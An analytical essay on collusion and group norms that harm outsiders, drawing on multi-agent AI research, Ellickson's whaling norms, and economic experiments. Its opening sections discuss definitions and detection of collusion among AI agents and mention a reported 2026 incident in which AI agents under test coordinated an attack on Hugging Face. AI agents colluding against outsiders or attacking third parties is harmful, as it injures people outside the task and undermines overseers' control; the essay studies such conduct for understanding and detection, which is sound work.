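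*Algorithmic collusion* (2021) gives the economic definition of collusion as a coordinated strategy by which firms increase their joint profits, "usually" at consumers' expense. The word "usually" makes harm to consumers optional, so the definition requires only that the members benefit (a positive *M*). Collusion in this sense is roughly a member-benefiting norm among firms.

*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines collusion more strictly. The agents must coordinate secretly, depart from the rules the system's designer intended, and benefit at the expense of others. This definition excludes a cartel that publishes its price list and agents whose designer told them to keep prices high, even though customers pay the same as they would under collusion.

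Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, report a definition without secrecy or intent. It comes from Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*. A joint policy specifies how all the agents in a game behave. A new joint policy is weakly collusive, relative to a baseline policy, for a set of colluders against a set of victims if:

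1. there are at least two colluders and at least one victim, and no agent is both;
2. every colluder has a higher expected utility than under the baseline;
3. every victim has a lower expected utility than under the baseline.

It is strongly collusive if both policies are also Nash equilibria. According to Rose and colleagues, Foxabbott and colleagues dropped secrecy because agents do the same harm whether or not they hide their actions, and dropped intention partly for the same reason and partly to avoid assuming that artificial systems have intentions.

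The price norm meets these conditions, with the eight established owners as colluders and the customers as victims. The two newcomers are also victims, even though they belong to the group that holds the norm. Staying late to help colleagues meets the conditions too, because the definition doesn't depend on how the owners' gain compares with the neighbours' loss.

*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) uses a measure that does weigh them. The paper concerns systems whose participants jointly train a model without pooling their data. Its "Price of Cooperation" is positive if a group's coordinated change of strategy raises total welfare, and negative if the change lowers it. At +3, staying late would count as benign cooperation. The two approaches can also give different results in practice. In one card game in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*,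 the colluders' average scores rose by far more than their victims' fell, so a sum of points would have favoured the collusion.

The definition from Foxabbott and colleagues is broad. The colluders and victims need not include everyone, so any change that helps at least two agents and harms at least one is weakly collusive for some choice of colluders and victims. When the owners start treating their waste, two people downstream who gain from it qualify as colluders against the owners, even if they did nothing. Foxabbott and colleagues describe colluders as agents who "act to jointly benefit" at a victim's expense, but the three conditions in their definition don't require colluders to act.

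Rose and colleagues also argue that the definition reintroduces intention, because it assumes that each agent has a known utility, and it isn't clear that language models have coherent utilities. This problem seems avoidable, since the utilities could be scores that an evaluator assigns.

The point about outsiders is stronger. Harm counts only if the victims are players in the game. In a 2026 security incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a separate company. The agents did not leave one another worse off, and Hugging Face, like the pedestrian at the crossing, had no row or column in the payoff table. A modeller could add it as a player with no moves, but would first have to notice that it was affected.

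Rose and colleagues propose a definition of collusion that relies on an external party, such as a platform's operator, to say which actions are harmful. A group colludes if its members have communicated, directly or indirectly, and each then takes a harmful action. Observing another agent's past actions counts as communication. Ideally, they would also require that the communication caused the action, but they drop this requirement because researchers often cannot rerun events without the communication. Their definition can cover Hugging Face, as long as the external party cares about outsiders. An operator who profits from high prices, for example, might not label them harmful.

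*Colosseum* also depends on the designer's choice of objective, because it defines collusion as a coalition steering the system away from its intended objective. If that objective were the sellers' joint profit, two agents that secretly agreed to charge customers less would count as colluding.

Sivachandran and Paleja avoid the problem of missing victims by giving the third party its own welfare function, even though it makes no moves. They also require the agents to sustain the outcome through what the economist Abreu called a simple penal code. The agents follow an agreed course until one of them deviates, then switch to a course that punishes the deviator. The code holds if no agent can gain more by deviating than it would lose through punishment. This applies to the punishers too, so they must do at least as well by punishing as by refusing to.

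For example, suppose an owner can gain 5 this month by undercutting her colleagues, but their punishment will cost her 2 in every later month. If each month counts δ times as much as the one before, the punishment costs her 2δ/(1 − δ) in total. She keeps to the agreed price if δ is at least 5/7, or about 0.71.

To detect such codes, Sivachandran and Paleja compare an agent's behavior after another agent cooperates to its behavior after a defection. If an owner cuts her price 10% of the time after cooperation and 90% of the time after defection, the distance between the two patterns is 0.8 on their scale from 0 to 1. As a remedy, they subtract a penalty proportional to this distance from a learning agent's reward, so that retaliation no longer benefits the agent.

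But an owner who stops lending tools to people who keep them could produce the same figure of 0.8. The distance measures retaliation, which can support good norms as well as bad ones. Only the separate condition, that the third party is worse off than under competition, distinguishes the price norm from the tool norm. The penalty doesn't include that condition, so applying it to the tool lenders could undermine a norm that harms nobody.

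The table sets out the main differences.

| Source | Who must lose? | Relative to what? | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic collusion* | Nobody, though consumers usually do | No explicit baseline | Coordination that raises joint profits |
| *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* | Others | No explicit baseline | Secrecy and departure from the designer's rules |
| Foxabbott and colleagues | Every victim | Any chosen policy | Every colluder gains |
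| *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* | Society in total | Any chosen strategies | A group changes its strategy |
| *Colosseum* | The system's intended objective | The best joint outcome | Coordination |
| Sivachandran and Paleja | A third party | Single-round Nash equilibrium | Punishment of deviators |
| Rose and colleagues | Whoever the external party says | The external party's judgment | Communication |

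### Does all competition harm outsiders?

One could object that if harm to outsiders counts against a norm, then a norm of serving customers as well as possible is antisocial, because it always harms rivals. For example, if one chair maker finds a faster way to make chairs and lowers her price, the others lose sales.

The simplest reply is to count the customers as well. Abandoning the price norm reverses its row in the table, so the owners lose 8, the customers gain 12, and society is better off by 4. This reply doesn't justify every kind of competition. If two owners each spend 2 on bigger signs that only draw customers from each other, society loses 4. The reply also doesn't help anyone who accepts the no-harm rule, since the rivals still lose.

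Sivachandran and Paleja's definition suggests another reply, which is to use competition as the baseline. Ordinary competition then cannot count as collusion, because it leaves the third party exactly as well off as the baseline does. This works well for pricing, but it does not count harm that competition itself causes. If competing workshops all dump their waste because treatment is expensive, the people downstream are no worse off than under the Nash equilibrium, which already harms them.

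A defender of competition could also point out that Foxabbott and colleagues require at least two colluders, which excludes a single owner with a better method if she is the only one who gains. But if two owners develop the method together, both gain and their rivals lose, so they are weakly collusive even if every customer gets a cheaper chair.

The labelling guide in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) uses a narrower test for language-model agents that run competing shops in a simulation. It classes buying supplies together as neutral, because this benefits the agents without removing consumers' choice. Coordination that reduces consumers' choice or harms excluded competitors counts as collusion.

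The difference depends on the agents' position in each market. They are the only sellers at their location, so customers there cannot avoid a joint price by buying from someone else. But they account for very little of their suppliers' business, which comes from thousands of customers, so buying together hardly affects those suppliers. If the owners in the invented town bought most of the timber in their valley, the sawmill would not have enough other customers to protect it, and its losses would count as losses to outsiders.

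## Why do groups adopt norms that harm outsiders?

When one workshop owner in the invented town cuts her price, the others lose customers, so they have a reason to want a norm against undercutting. Customers have a reason to want the opposite norm, because high prices hurt them. Yet only the owners have the norm they want. Coleman traced the demand for norms to externalities like these, and his theory also helps explain why some demands go unmet.

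### From wanting a norm to having one

Under Coleman's definition, quoted in *Coleman on the elementary actor* (2012), a norm exists when other people, rather than the person acting, hold the socially defined right to control an action. In Opp's account of the theory, people want this right when the action affects many of them in a similar way and they can't easily buy control over it, either in a market or through a private deal. A non-smoker could pay the smoker beside her to stop, but most people would frown on the offer. Opp adds that if such payments were normal, anyone could make money by smoking next to a non-smoker.

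People who want a norm still have to enforce it. Enforcement takes time and loses the enforcer goodwill, while everyone who wants the norm benefits, so each person would rather leave it to somebody else. Coleman illustrates this with Aesop's fable of the mice, who would all be safer if the cat wore a bell, though none of them wants to tie it on. His solution is close social ties, which let people act jointly against an offender. Money and time also help, since people can use them to organize protests, hire lawyers and buy newspaper advertisements.

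The eight established owners in the town know one another, and each gains £200 a month from the price norm. Customers lose £1,200 a month between them, or £3 each if there are 400 customers. To save that £3 a month, a customer would have to find the others, agree with them on a fair price and organise a boycott.

Opp argues that an externality people regard as minor creates no demand for a norm. For example, they put up with crying children and ringing phones on trains unless the noise is very loud or frequent. If he is right, a large loss can create no demand for a norm if it is spread across so many people that each loses little. He also expects friends to talk one another out of hopeless causes, such as asking the city of Venice to give every student €2,000. Customers who think a boycott will fail may therefore discourage the few who want to try.

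By this reasoning, people have an advantage when they are few, well connected and strongly affected, whether or not they belong to the group that holds the norm. If three building firms bought everything the workshops made, they could easily agree to resist the owners' price. But the group's members often have this advantage, because the ties that make them a group also let them enforce the norm.

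### Ellickson's hypothesis

Coleman's theory is mainly about when a norm will arise, while the legal scholar Robert Ellickson tried to predict what the norm will require. His *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms* (1989) proposed that people in a close-knit group tend to develop wealth-maximising norms for everyday problems.

A group is close-knit if its members have continuing relationships that give each of them enough power and information to exercise informal control over the others. A norm is wealth-maximising if it minimises the sum of two kinds of cost that the members objectively incur:

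- Transaction costs are the costs of reaching, applying and enforcing arrangements, including the time people spend arguing about them.
- Deadweight losses are gains that nobody receives because people failed to make a worthwhile trade or do worthwhile work.

Reducing arguments over rewards often weakens people's incentives to work, and vice versa. A rule that rewards everyone exactly in proportion to their work gives them good reasons to work, but they will argue about who did what. A crude rule settles arguments quickly but may leave useful work unrewarded.

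The sum includes only members' costs. Ellickson also states the hypothesis as a claim that members define their rights to maximise their joint wealth, which amounts to maximising *M*. Since the hypothesis doesn't include *O*, it is compatible with norms that help outsiders, leave them alone or ruin them.

### Who owned a harpooned whale?

Ellickson's evidence comes from high-seas whaling between about 1750 and 1870. American court records from the 1850s onwards give values of more than $2,000 for single whales, when an average American family earned perhaps $600 to $800 a year. Crews often had competing claims, for example when one ship harpooned a whale and lost it, and another killed it later.

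Whalers hunted in every ocean, but Ellickson considers them close-knit. Their ships often met at sea, where the officers visited each other to exchange news, letters and supplies. Many captains came from a few small ports in New England, so a captain who cheated another could expect gossip at home. The island of Nantucket had supplied British whaling ships with 149 captains by 1812. Ellickson found no evidence that a government or trade association made the rules these captains followed.

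Whalers used none of three possible rules for deciding who owned a whale. The simplest would have given it to whoever had hold of the carcass, but a crew could then have waited while others hunted, attached a stronger line and towed the whale away. Giving it to the ship that made the kill would have left crews with too little reason to wound a whale that others might finish off. Giving it to the first crew with a reasonable prospect of a catch would have caused constant arguments.

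British whalers off Greenland used the fast-fish rule. A crew owned a whale, dead or alive, for as long as a line or something else fastened it to their boat or ship. If it came loose, anyone could take it. They hunted right whales, which are slow and fairly docile, so a harpoon line usually held. The rule therefore rewarded the crew that had done the hardest part of the work, and it was usually obvious whether a whale was attached. Right whales often sank after death, forcing the crew to cut the line, and floated up again days later. By then the ship that had killed the whale might be far away, and the rule let whoever found the carcass use it.

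The same rule would have worked badly for sperm whales, which swim faster, dive deeper and fight harder. A line was so more likely to break, or the crew might have to cut it to save their boat. American whalers who hunted them tended to use a different rule, "iron holds the whale". The crew that first fixed a harpoon in the animal had the sole right to it while they stayed in fresh pursuit. In some places they also had to claim it before another crew began stripping the blubber.

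This rule also suited the drogue, a float that whalers tied to the harpoon line and threw overboard to tire the whale and mark its position. A whale towing a drogue was not attached to any boat, so the fast-fish rule would not have protected the harpooners' claim. Sperm whales swim in schools, so a crew that had to secure each whale before striking the next would have caught fewer. Whalers could argue over whether a pursuit was still fresh, but on Ellickson's account they accepted these disputes because losing more whales would have been worse.

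Around the Galápagos Islands, a crew that had attached a drogue to a whale split the whale equally with the ship that finally took it. Under this rule, the first ship to reach a large school could attach drogues to as many whales as possible and leave later arrivals to kill them.

Whalers varied their rules by fishery, although the hypothesis might suggest varying them by species. Ellickson replies that one rule for each fishery was probably easier to administer, and that crews had to keep their boats and harpoons ready before they knew which species they would meet. Both replies are reasonable, but he worked them out after seeing what the whalers did. He concedes that explanations after the fact risk being too neat and that successful predictions would be better evidence. Because the records are fragmentary, he also could not say with confidence when and where whalers changed from one rule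 to the other.

### Why whalers did not protect the whales

Rules that helped nineteenth-century whaling crews share the work of hunting also made overhunting easier. The whalers depleted their fisheries so fast that they had to search ever more remote seas. Ellickson considers the objection that wealth-maximising norms would have set quotas or protected young and female whales.

One of his replies is that whalers could not have managed quotas informally. Setting accurate quotas would have required a good scientific understanding of how whales breed, and enforcing them would have required monitoring catches around the world. A legal system or a formal trade association might have managed this, but captains could not have done it through gossip. Whalers who understood the danger could therefore reasonably have ignored it when they made their norms.

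His other reply is that rapid depletion may have benefited the whalers of southern New England. They might have feared that newcomers they couldn't control, from the southern United States, Japan or other ports, would take any whales they spared.

As an invented example, suppose the New Englanders can take whales worth 10 now, or leave them to breed and produce a catch worth 14 later. If newcomers have a 50% chance of taking the later catch, waiting is worth 7 to each side on average. Compared with waiting, killing the whales now leaves the New Englanders 3 better off and the newcomers 7 worse off, a combined loss of 4. More generally, if newcomers take the later catch with probability *q*, the New Englanders do better by killing now whenever 14(1 − *q*) is less than 10, or *q* is greater than 2/7 (about 0.29).

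Ellickson draws the same general lesson, that a norm may harm outsiders more than it benefits the group. But he presents the quick kill as a plausible strategy, and doesn't show that anyone followed it or cite a captain who reasoned this way.

The reply also changes who belongs to the group. Earlier in the essay, Ellickson describes the international whaling community as tight-knit and infers from scant evidence that its norms bound ships of all nations. British crews would then be members, and their losses from depletion would count. But when he discusses the quick kill, he considers only the interests of whalers centred in southern New England. For almost any norm, an analyst who can redraw the group after seeing the outcome can probably find a group whose wealth that norm maximises. The point about quotas is more convincing because it doesn't depend on attributing a strategy to anyone.

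### Norms that fail their own members

Another explanation of the overhunting is that the whalers had bad norms. The legal scholar Eric Posner argues in *Law, economics, and inefficient norms* (1996) that close-knit groups are likely to have norms that prevent their members from gaining all they could by acting together. He attributes this to unequal information, strategic behaviour and moral tradition.

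Each of these could happen in the invented town. Owners who can't tell whether a colleague delivered late because she was lazy or because her timber was bad may adopt a rule that shames her either way. One owner might block a better rule to extract a concession from the others. The owners might also keep condemning Sunday work because their parents did, long after the reason for the rule has gone.

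Posner also explains that such norms are hard to correct because many people have to change how they react to one another's conduct, and they react more or less unconsciously. *Norms in Law and Economics* (McAdams and Rasmusen, 2003) reviews further problems raised by other scholars. Kaplow and Shavell point out that people often learn norms as children and feel guilty when they break them, which makes the norms simpler than the best rule and slow to change. McAdams's own example is a "nosy" norm, which satisfies the majority's mild preferences about how others live but harms the minority much more than it benefits the majority.

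If Posner is right, the survival of a norm that harms outsiders isn't evidence that members gain from it. Like the workshop owners' norm of avenging insults, it may hurt members as well as outsiders. Reformers should then check whether members benefit before assuming they will defend the norm.

The dispute between Posner and the optimists is mostly about how norms affect a group's own members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that legal scholars have praised norms as efficient alternatives to law that may make people take account of the harm they do. Even leading optimists don't expect this when the harm falls on outsiders. Posner summarises one well-known version of the optimistic view as saying that efficient norms emerge in close-knit groups whose cooperation does not have negative externalities. McAdams and Rasmusen report that the legal scholars Ellickson and Robert Cooter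 are optimistic about norms that affect only members but pessimistic about norms between groups, where nobody has an incentive to count the external effects.

### Norms that show commitment

Some norms don't arise from any obvious externality. In his discussion of Coleman, Opp mentions table manners that people copy from higher classes and special words that groups invent to be different. Neither Coleman's account of demand nor Ellickson's calculation of costs readily explains why a group would create differences for their own sake.

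Opp (2026), in *How to integrate theories of norm emergence*, combines the two theories and explains such cases by adding that norms can arise because following them signals that the group is distinctive and that its members are committed to it. His example is the Hells Angels motorcycle club. He takes transaction costs and cooperation from Ellickson as steps between close social ties and the emergence of norms. He also adds "overarching norms" as a condition. These are roughly the broad expectations, such as being a good neighbour, under which more specific norms can form.

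A signal of commitment works only if less committed people find it too burdensome to imitate. Suppose club membership is worth 10 to a committed member and 4 to someone who wants only the occasional benefit. If a requirement reduces that value by 6 for each of them, the committed member will stay and the other will leave. If it reduced the value by only 2, both would stay, and other members couldn't tell who was more committed.

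Members could signal commitment without hurting anyone outside the club, for example by giving up their weekends to repair one another's motorcycles. But a requirement to cut ties with former friends, or to join in a quarrel with a rival club, would also be a burden to a half-hearted member. Harm to outsiders might then persist because it helps members prove their loyalty, even if they gained nothing else from it. This explanation extends Opp's idea and would need evidence from actual groups.

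### Why outsiders' losses go uncounted

Posner writes that all people help create the norms that affect them by approving or disapproving of what others do. That is a fair description of members, but it is doubtful for outsiders. For example, a customer can disapprove of the owners' price for years without any owner learning of it or caring.

McAdams and Rasmusen describe a norm in Chicago under which anyone who digs the snow out of a parking space is entitled to use it. They imagine further rules under which a street's residents can change the norm only by explicit agreement among themselves, and only the "owner" of a space may punish an intruder, perhaps by breaking a car window. A nurse who drives in to visit a patient could then have her window broken, even though she had no say in the norm and has no recognised way to retaliate.

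An outsider's disapproval also tends to matter less to members than a fellow member's. McAdams and Rasmusen treat esteem as something people value for its own sake. An owner who undercuts her colleagues loses the esteem of people she sees every week, while one who keeps her price high loses at most the esteem of strangers. Customers also can't punish high prices by taking their business elsewhere when the members control the whole market.

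Members may not notice the harm. Furniture makers who agree to keep prices high can see a colleague's empty order book, but not the families who decide against buying a table. Whalers could see the whales they caught, but not how many would be left in thirty years. Calling a norm ethical can make the harm even harder to see. In 1975 the US Supreme Court considered whether a bar association could expel lawyers as unethical for charging less than a posted minimum fee. A lawyer who believes that low fees are unethical has little reason to ask how much the minimum costs his clients.

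A group can impose heavy costs on outsiders without ill will, because its members respond only to the gains and losses they notice among themselves. Coleman supposed that the people who start or help maintain a norm see themselves as benefiting from it. If people react to one another as unconsciously as Posner believes, they may not even have that thought.

### What can restrain a group

Outsiders can sometimes pay a group to adopt a better norm. For example, people downstream could pay the workshop owners to treat their waste. They would first have to find one another, divide the bill and check that the owners kept their word. If this costs more than the 7 that treatment adds to society's total, the deal isn't worth making. Coleman's theory starts from situations where such deals are impractical.

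Repeated dealings can also protect outsiders. A regular customer can threaten to stay away if an owner sells him bad timber, but a tourist can't make that threat because he wouldn't have come back anyway. People who deal with a group only once, and people not yet born, lack this protection.

Members can enforce a norm through repeated dealings only while they expect those dealings to continue. McAdams and Rasmusen explain that if two purely selfish players know which round of a prisoner's dilemma will be the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Ellickson suspects that something similar happened in American whaling. The five reported American cases about the ownership of whales at sea all arose in the Sea of Okhotsk, mostly from catches made between 1852 and 1862, when the industry was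 beginning to decline. Some captains may have thought they had little future in whaling to protect. The same decline would also weaken a norm that harmed outsiders, because members rely on repeated dealings to enforce it.

On Cape Cod, whalers' norms also benefited people outside the industry. Whalers there killed finback whales with bomb-lances, and the carcasses sank and washed ashore days later. By custom, the whaler kept the whale but paid a small reward to whoever found it on the beach. Ellickson suggests that offshore whalers could control beachcombers through the ties of a small, remote community. Whalers also needed the finders, since they were unlikely to recover a whale that nobody reported. Either reason would have put the finders in a better position than the newcomers in Ellickson's story of the quick kill, who had no ties to New England and nothing its whalers needed.

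A conscience can protect people who have no power. McAdams and Rasmusen report Kaplow and Shavell's assumption that people can learn to feel guilty about broad kinds of act, such as lying, but not about each act according to its effects. An owner who feels guilty whenever she lies will feel guilty about lying to a tourist. A moral rule's simplicity makes it inefficient in some cases, but can also extend it to outsiders. This won't help outsiders much if the group teaches its members that lying to them doesn't count as lying.

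Law can represent outsiders more directly, because a legislature governs both a group's members and the people outside it. A legislature can also set quotas and pay inspectors, which the whalers' informal system could not. Courts are less certain to help. In the dozen reported British and American cases about who owned a whale carcass, judges deferred to whatever customs the whalers could prove. Both sides wanted the whale, so nobody was in court to argue for catching fewer.

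Members may also ignore the law. Ellickson found that ranchers in Shasta County, California, settled disputes over straying cattle by neighbourly norms even though they had the right to sue. McAdams and Rasmusen note that groups often have a norm against using one's legal rights at all. McAdams has argued that market competition might also fail to eliminate racial discrimination where social norms require people to discriminate.

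Legislators face pressure from the same groups. Posner summarises the argument that an interest group will lobby when its gain exceeds the cost of lobbying, while members of the public won't resist if each of them loses less than resistance would cost. In the town, an owner who gains £200 a month has a reason to write to her representative, but a customer who loses £3 probably doesn't. The owners might persuade the legislature to turn their price norm into a law.

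## Do people who cooperate within a group spare outsiders?

The workshop owners can ignore what their price norm costs customers partly because they never see the loss. In a laboratory, an experimenter can show every player what each choice costs a stranger. If players still cooperate just as much when their cooperation harms someone outside the group, ignorance can't be the only reason people follow norms that harm outsiders.

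People who don't want to hurt outsiders may still refuse to give up anything to protect them. Some experiments therefore let players help their group without harming anyone, while in others cooperating with the group harms outsiders.

### Helping one's own group with or without hurting another

Parochial altruism combines a willingness to make sacrifices for one's own group with hostility towards outsiders. A soldier who risks his life in an attack may be a parochial altruist, or he may care only about his comrades and regret the enemy's losses. The attack doesn't show which motive he has, because it helps one side and hurts the other at once. Simple laboratory games of group conflict are ambiguous in the same way when players can help their own team only by taking money from the other team.

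In *"In-group Love" and "Out-group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict*, Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) designed a game that separates these two motives. Players are divided into two groups, and each player receives some money, which she can keep or contribute to either of two pools. Contributing to the first pool benefits her own group at a cost to her. Contributing to the second does the same and also harms the members of the other group.

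Suppose each group has three players, and each player has 10 tokens. A token is worth 2 points to a player who keeps it. If she puts it in the within-group pool, she and her two teammates get 1 point each. If she puts it in the between-group pool, they still get 1 point each, but each member of the other group loses 1. The table shows how contributing one token changes the players' points compared with keeping it. The last row is a variant discussed below.

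| Where the token goes | Contributor | Two teammates together | Other group together | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-group pool | −1 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Between-group pool | −1 | +2 | −3 | −2 |
| Pool that also helps the other group | −1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |

A selfish player keeps all her tokens, because she loses a point on every token she contributes. If all six players do this, each ends up with 20 points. If everyone contributes everything to the within-group pools, each gets 30. If everyone contributes everything to the between-group pools, each gains 30 from her own group's pool and loses 30 to the other group's, which leaves her with nothing.

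A token given to either pool helps the player's team equally and reduces her own points by the same amount, so her choice between the pools depends only on how she regards the other group. Suppose a teammate's point matters *w* times as much to her as one of her own, and an outsider's point *v* times as much. Contributing a token to the within-group pool is worthwhile if 2*w* is greater than 1. She prefers the between-group pool only if *v* is negative, meaning that she counts an outsider's loss as a gain.

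If the between-group pool were the only one, a player would contribute when 2*w* is greater than 1 + 3*v*. With a *w* of 0.8 and a *v* of 0, she would contribute even though she has nothing against the other group. If her *v* were 0.3 instead, she would keep her tokens, and an observer might think she was selfish. If the within-group pool were also available, she would contribute to it in both cases and hurt nobody.

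In the experiment, players contributed almost exclusively to the within-group pool. Halevy and colleagues also let some groups talk among themselves before playing, which increased cooperation within the group but not contributions to the harmful pool. This is evidence against the idea that group loyalty brings hostility to outsiders, at least among players who have no quarrel with the other group. Even the few contributions to the harmful pool may not have come from hatred, since a player who wants her group to come out ahead also has a reason to make the other group poorer.

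The result doesn't show that the players cared about outsiders. A player who values everyone's points equally chooses the within-group pool, but so does one who gives outsiders no thought, as long as she has some slight reason not to harm them. *"Ingroup Love" and "Outgroup Hate" in Intergroup Conflict between Natural Groups* (Weisel and Böhm, 2015) came closer to distinguishing these players with a new version of the game, in which players could benefit their own group either with or without helping the other group. In the illustrative numbers above, the choice is between the table's first and last rows. A player gives up nothing extra by helping the other group, so one who deliberately avoids it must want either to keep outsiders from benefiting or to keep her own group ahead.

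Weisel and Böhm also used groups that existed outside the laboratory, such as fans of football clubs and supporters of political parties. These players were generally reluctant to actively harm the other group, unless the two groups differed in their moral views. Greater enmity between the groups made players less generous, but only in the version of the game where they could express it by withholding help.

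The evidence therefore supports a weaker form of parochial altruism better than the hostile form. Many people will pay to help their own group and won't make an effort to hurt another group, but they may not help the other group even when helping is free. These preferences can lead to a norm that directs people's help towards fellow members, even if nobody wants to harm outsiders.

### When the group's gain is someone else's loss

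Players in the Halevy game could spare the other group without making their own group worse off. The workshop owners cannot, because their gain from a higher price comes from their customers. Engel and Rockenbach (2014), in *Give Everybody a Voice!*, gave players a simpler version of the owners' problem. Each group had four actors and three bystanders, and all seven received 20 tokens in every round. An actor could contribute 0, 10 or 20 tokens to a public good, a common fund that benefited every actor, including those who contributed nothing. The bystanders made no decisions.

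If *g* is an actor's own contribution and *G* is the total from all four, the payoffs in a round are:

- for an actor, 20 − *g* + 0.4*G*;
- for a bystander, 20 + *bG*, where *b* is −0.2, 0 or 0.2.

Each group played with a single value of *b*, so its contributions either harmed bystanders, had no effect on them or benefited them. An actor who contributes 10 tokens gets only 4 back, so a selfish actor contributes nothing. But if all four actors contribute everything, each earns 32 tokens instead of 20. When *b* is −0.2, this leaves each bystander with 4 tokens, and the actors' total gain of 48 equals the bystanders' total loss.

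Engel and Rockenbach chose these numbers so that contributions that harm bystanders leave the total payoff unchanged. Actors therefore couldn't justify contributing on the grounds that it would make everyone better off overall. The harm also counts against the actors' cooperation under only some of the standards for judging norms. Full contribution and no contribution are equally good if payoffs are simply added up. But contributing breaks the no-harm rule, and it is worse under maximin because the worst-off player's payoff falls from 20 to 4.

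In the first ten rounds, contributions did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The actors did not hold back when they learned after every round what the bystanders had earned. Each condition had only nine groups, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. In one of the paper's regressions, actors who harmed bystanders contributed 0.8 tokens more on average than those who did not affect them, with a standard error of about 1, so a reduction of much more than one token out of 20 is unlikely.

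The findings are less settled in *We Are Not Alone*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, Engel and Rockenbach. The abstract of the 2009 version reports that externalities had almost no effect without explicit norms. Once players had formed a norm for how much to contribute, they contributed less if their contributions affected bystanders, whether by harming or benefiting them. The abstract of the 2011 revision no longer makes the effect depend on a norm. It reports that players contributed less, whether their contributions harmed or benefited bystanders, whenever they risked earning less than the bystanders. Even the presence of unaffected bystanders reduced contributions.

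An actor who simply cared about bystanders would contribute more when contributions help them. In the notation used for the Halevy game, she contributes if 2*w* > 1 + *v* when the fund harms bystanders, and if 2*w* > 1 − *v* when it benefits them, so the second threshold is lower if *v* is positive. Contributions instead fell when the fund benefited bystanders, which suggests that the actors compared themselves with the bystanders and disliked paying for a fund that left bystanders richer than they were.

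In other experiments, people do hold back to protect outsiders. Engel and Zhurakhovska (2014), in *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities*, found that harm to outsiders significantly reduced people's readiness to cooperate if others do. Their main real-life example is a market with few sellers, who harm buyers if they collude successfully. Engel and Zhurakhovska argue that guilt can explain their results, but that a dislike of inequality, a wish to return kindness or a concern for the total payoff can't.

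*Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities* (2022) also connects restraint with guilt. In its experiment, two people played a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation could harm a passive third party. Each participant made choices both anonymously and with some personal information about the players. Guilt-averse women cooperated less often when cooperation could harm the third party, whether or not they had this information. Without the externality, men and women did not differ. An average over all players can therefore hide large differences in how strongly individuals respond to harm.

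People may also be more likely to spare outsiders they know. Delaney and Jacobson (2013), in *Those Outsiders*, studied a fund that benefits the people who pay into it and hurts others, as a dam can hurt people downstream. The harm halved contributions when members had closer contact with the outsiders, but made no difference otherwise. Differences in contact could explain why some experiments find restraint and others don't, though confirming this would require a study that varied contact within each design. The result also suggests that the town's furniture makers would respond more to a customer they had met than to the families who never came in.

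In theory, harm to outsiders could either weaken or strengthen cooperation within a group. *Conspiracy Against the Public* (2018) points out that if people care about outcomes for others, harm to outsiders should make collusion harder to sustain. But sociological theories of social ties and group comparison imply that two people may cooperate more firmly when outsiders would gain from a breakdown in their cooperation. Two owners who think of customers as opponents might keep to the agreed price partly because breaking the agreement would benefit customers.

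Low contributions are also hard to interpret as kindness, because an actor may give nothing to the harmful fund either to spare bystanders or to keep her money. Only a comparison with groups whose contributions harm nobody can separate these motives, and it can do so only on average, not for any particular player. Similarly, a driver at the crossroads who breaks a norm that traps pedestrians on the kerb may be thinking only of her own journey.

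### Lying for a partner

People can also cooperate by breaking a rule together. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, paired students in Germany for a game in which honesty and cooperation conflicted. Player A rolled a die in private and reported a number. Player B saw that number, then rolled a die in private and also reported a number. If the numbers matched, each player earned that many euros, so two reported sixes paid €6 each. If they differed, neither earned anything. Each pair played 20 rounds and was paid for one chosen at random.

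Nobody could check an individual roll, but the averages showed that players lied. Honest pairs would match one time in six, or about 3.3 times in 20 rounds, but the 20 pairs reported an average of 16.3 matches. Player A's average report was 5.02 instead of the expected 3.5, so the As were also lying to raise the value of a match. Ten of the 20 Bs reported a match in every round, which an honest player would have about a 3 in 10 quadrillion chance of doing.

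Weisel and Shalvi then changed the payoffs to find out why people lied.

| Who gained from a match | Average matches in 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Expected from honest players | 3.3 |
| A earned its value, B earned €1 whether or not the numbers matched | 8.3 |
| One person rolled and reported twice, and earned its value | 11.0 |
| A earned its value, B earned €1 for a match | 12.2 |
| A earned its value, B earned €6 for a match | 15.3 |
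| Both earned its value | 16.3 |

The figure of 8.3 reflects only B's willingness to lie for someone else's benefit, because B had nothing to gain from a match. B still reported more than twice as many matches as honest players would have. This helped B's partner at a third party's expense, much as a seller might keep to a cartel's price for her colleagues' sake.

Comparing pairs with individuals is harder to interpret, because the arrangements differ in more than the presence of a partner. Pairs reported about 48% more matches than people working alone, which Weisel and Shalvi attribute to the moral value people place on collaboration. But someone working alone has to tell both lies herself, whereas a pair can divide them. An A who reports a six might tell herself that she has only made a match worth more, and a B might tell himself that he has only copied the number already on the screen.

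In another condition, A received a fixed €1 in every round while B's payoff rule stayed the same. The number of matches fell by about as much as when B received the fixed sum, although only B decided whether the numbers matched. This suggests that Bs lied less when their partner wouldn't profit. But some of the drop could have another cause, because A had no reason to report high numbers when paid a fixed sum, and B earned less from matching a low number.

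Partners also responded to each other's conduct. In the pairs with equal interests, five As reported a six every time, and all five of their partners reported a match every time, compared with only five of the other 15 Bs. In one pair, A reported a four for the sixth time in a row and B answered with a six, giving up that round's money, arguably to suggest that they aim higher. After that, a shared expectation about what they would report could serve as an unspoken agreement.

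A second experiment, with 236 students in Nottingham, produced similar levels of lying. Doubling the payoffs made no difference. Adding £2 to every payoff, so that players earned something even without a match, seemed to reduce lying by partners with equal interests, but the difference from the ordinary version was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.08). In all three versions, pairs in which both players profited from matches reported more of them than pairs in which B earned a fixed sum.

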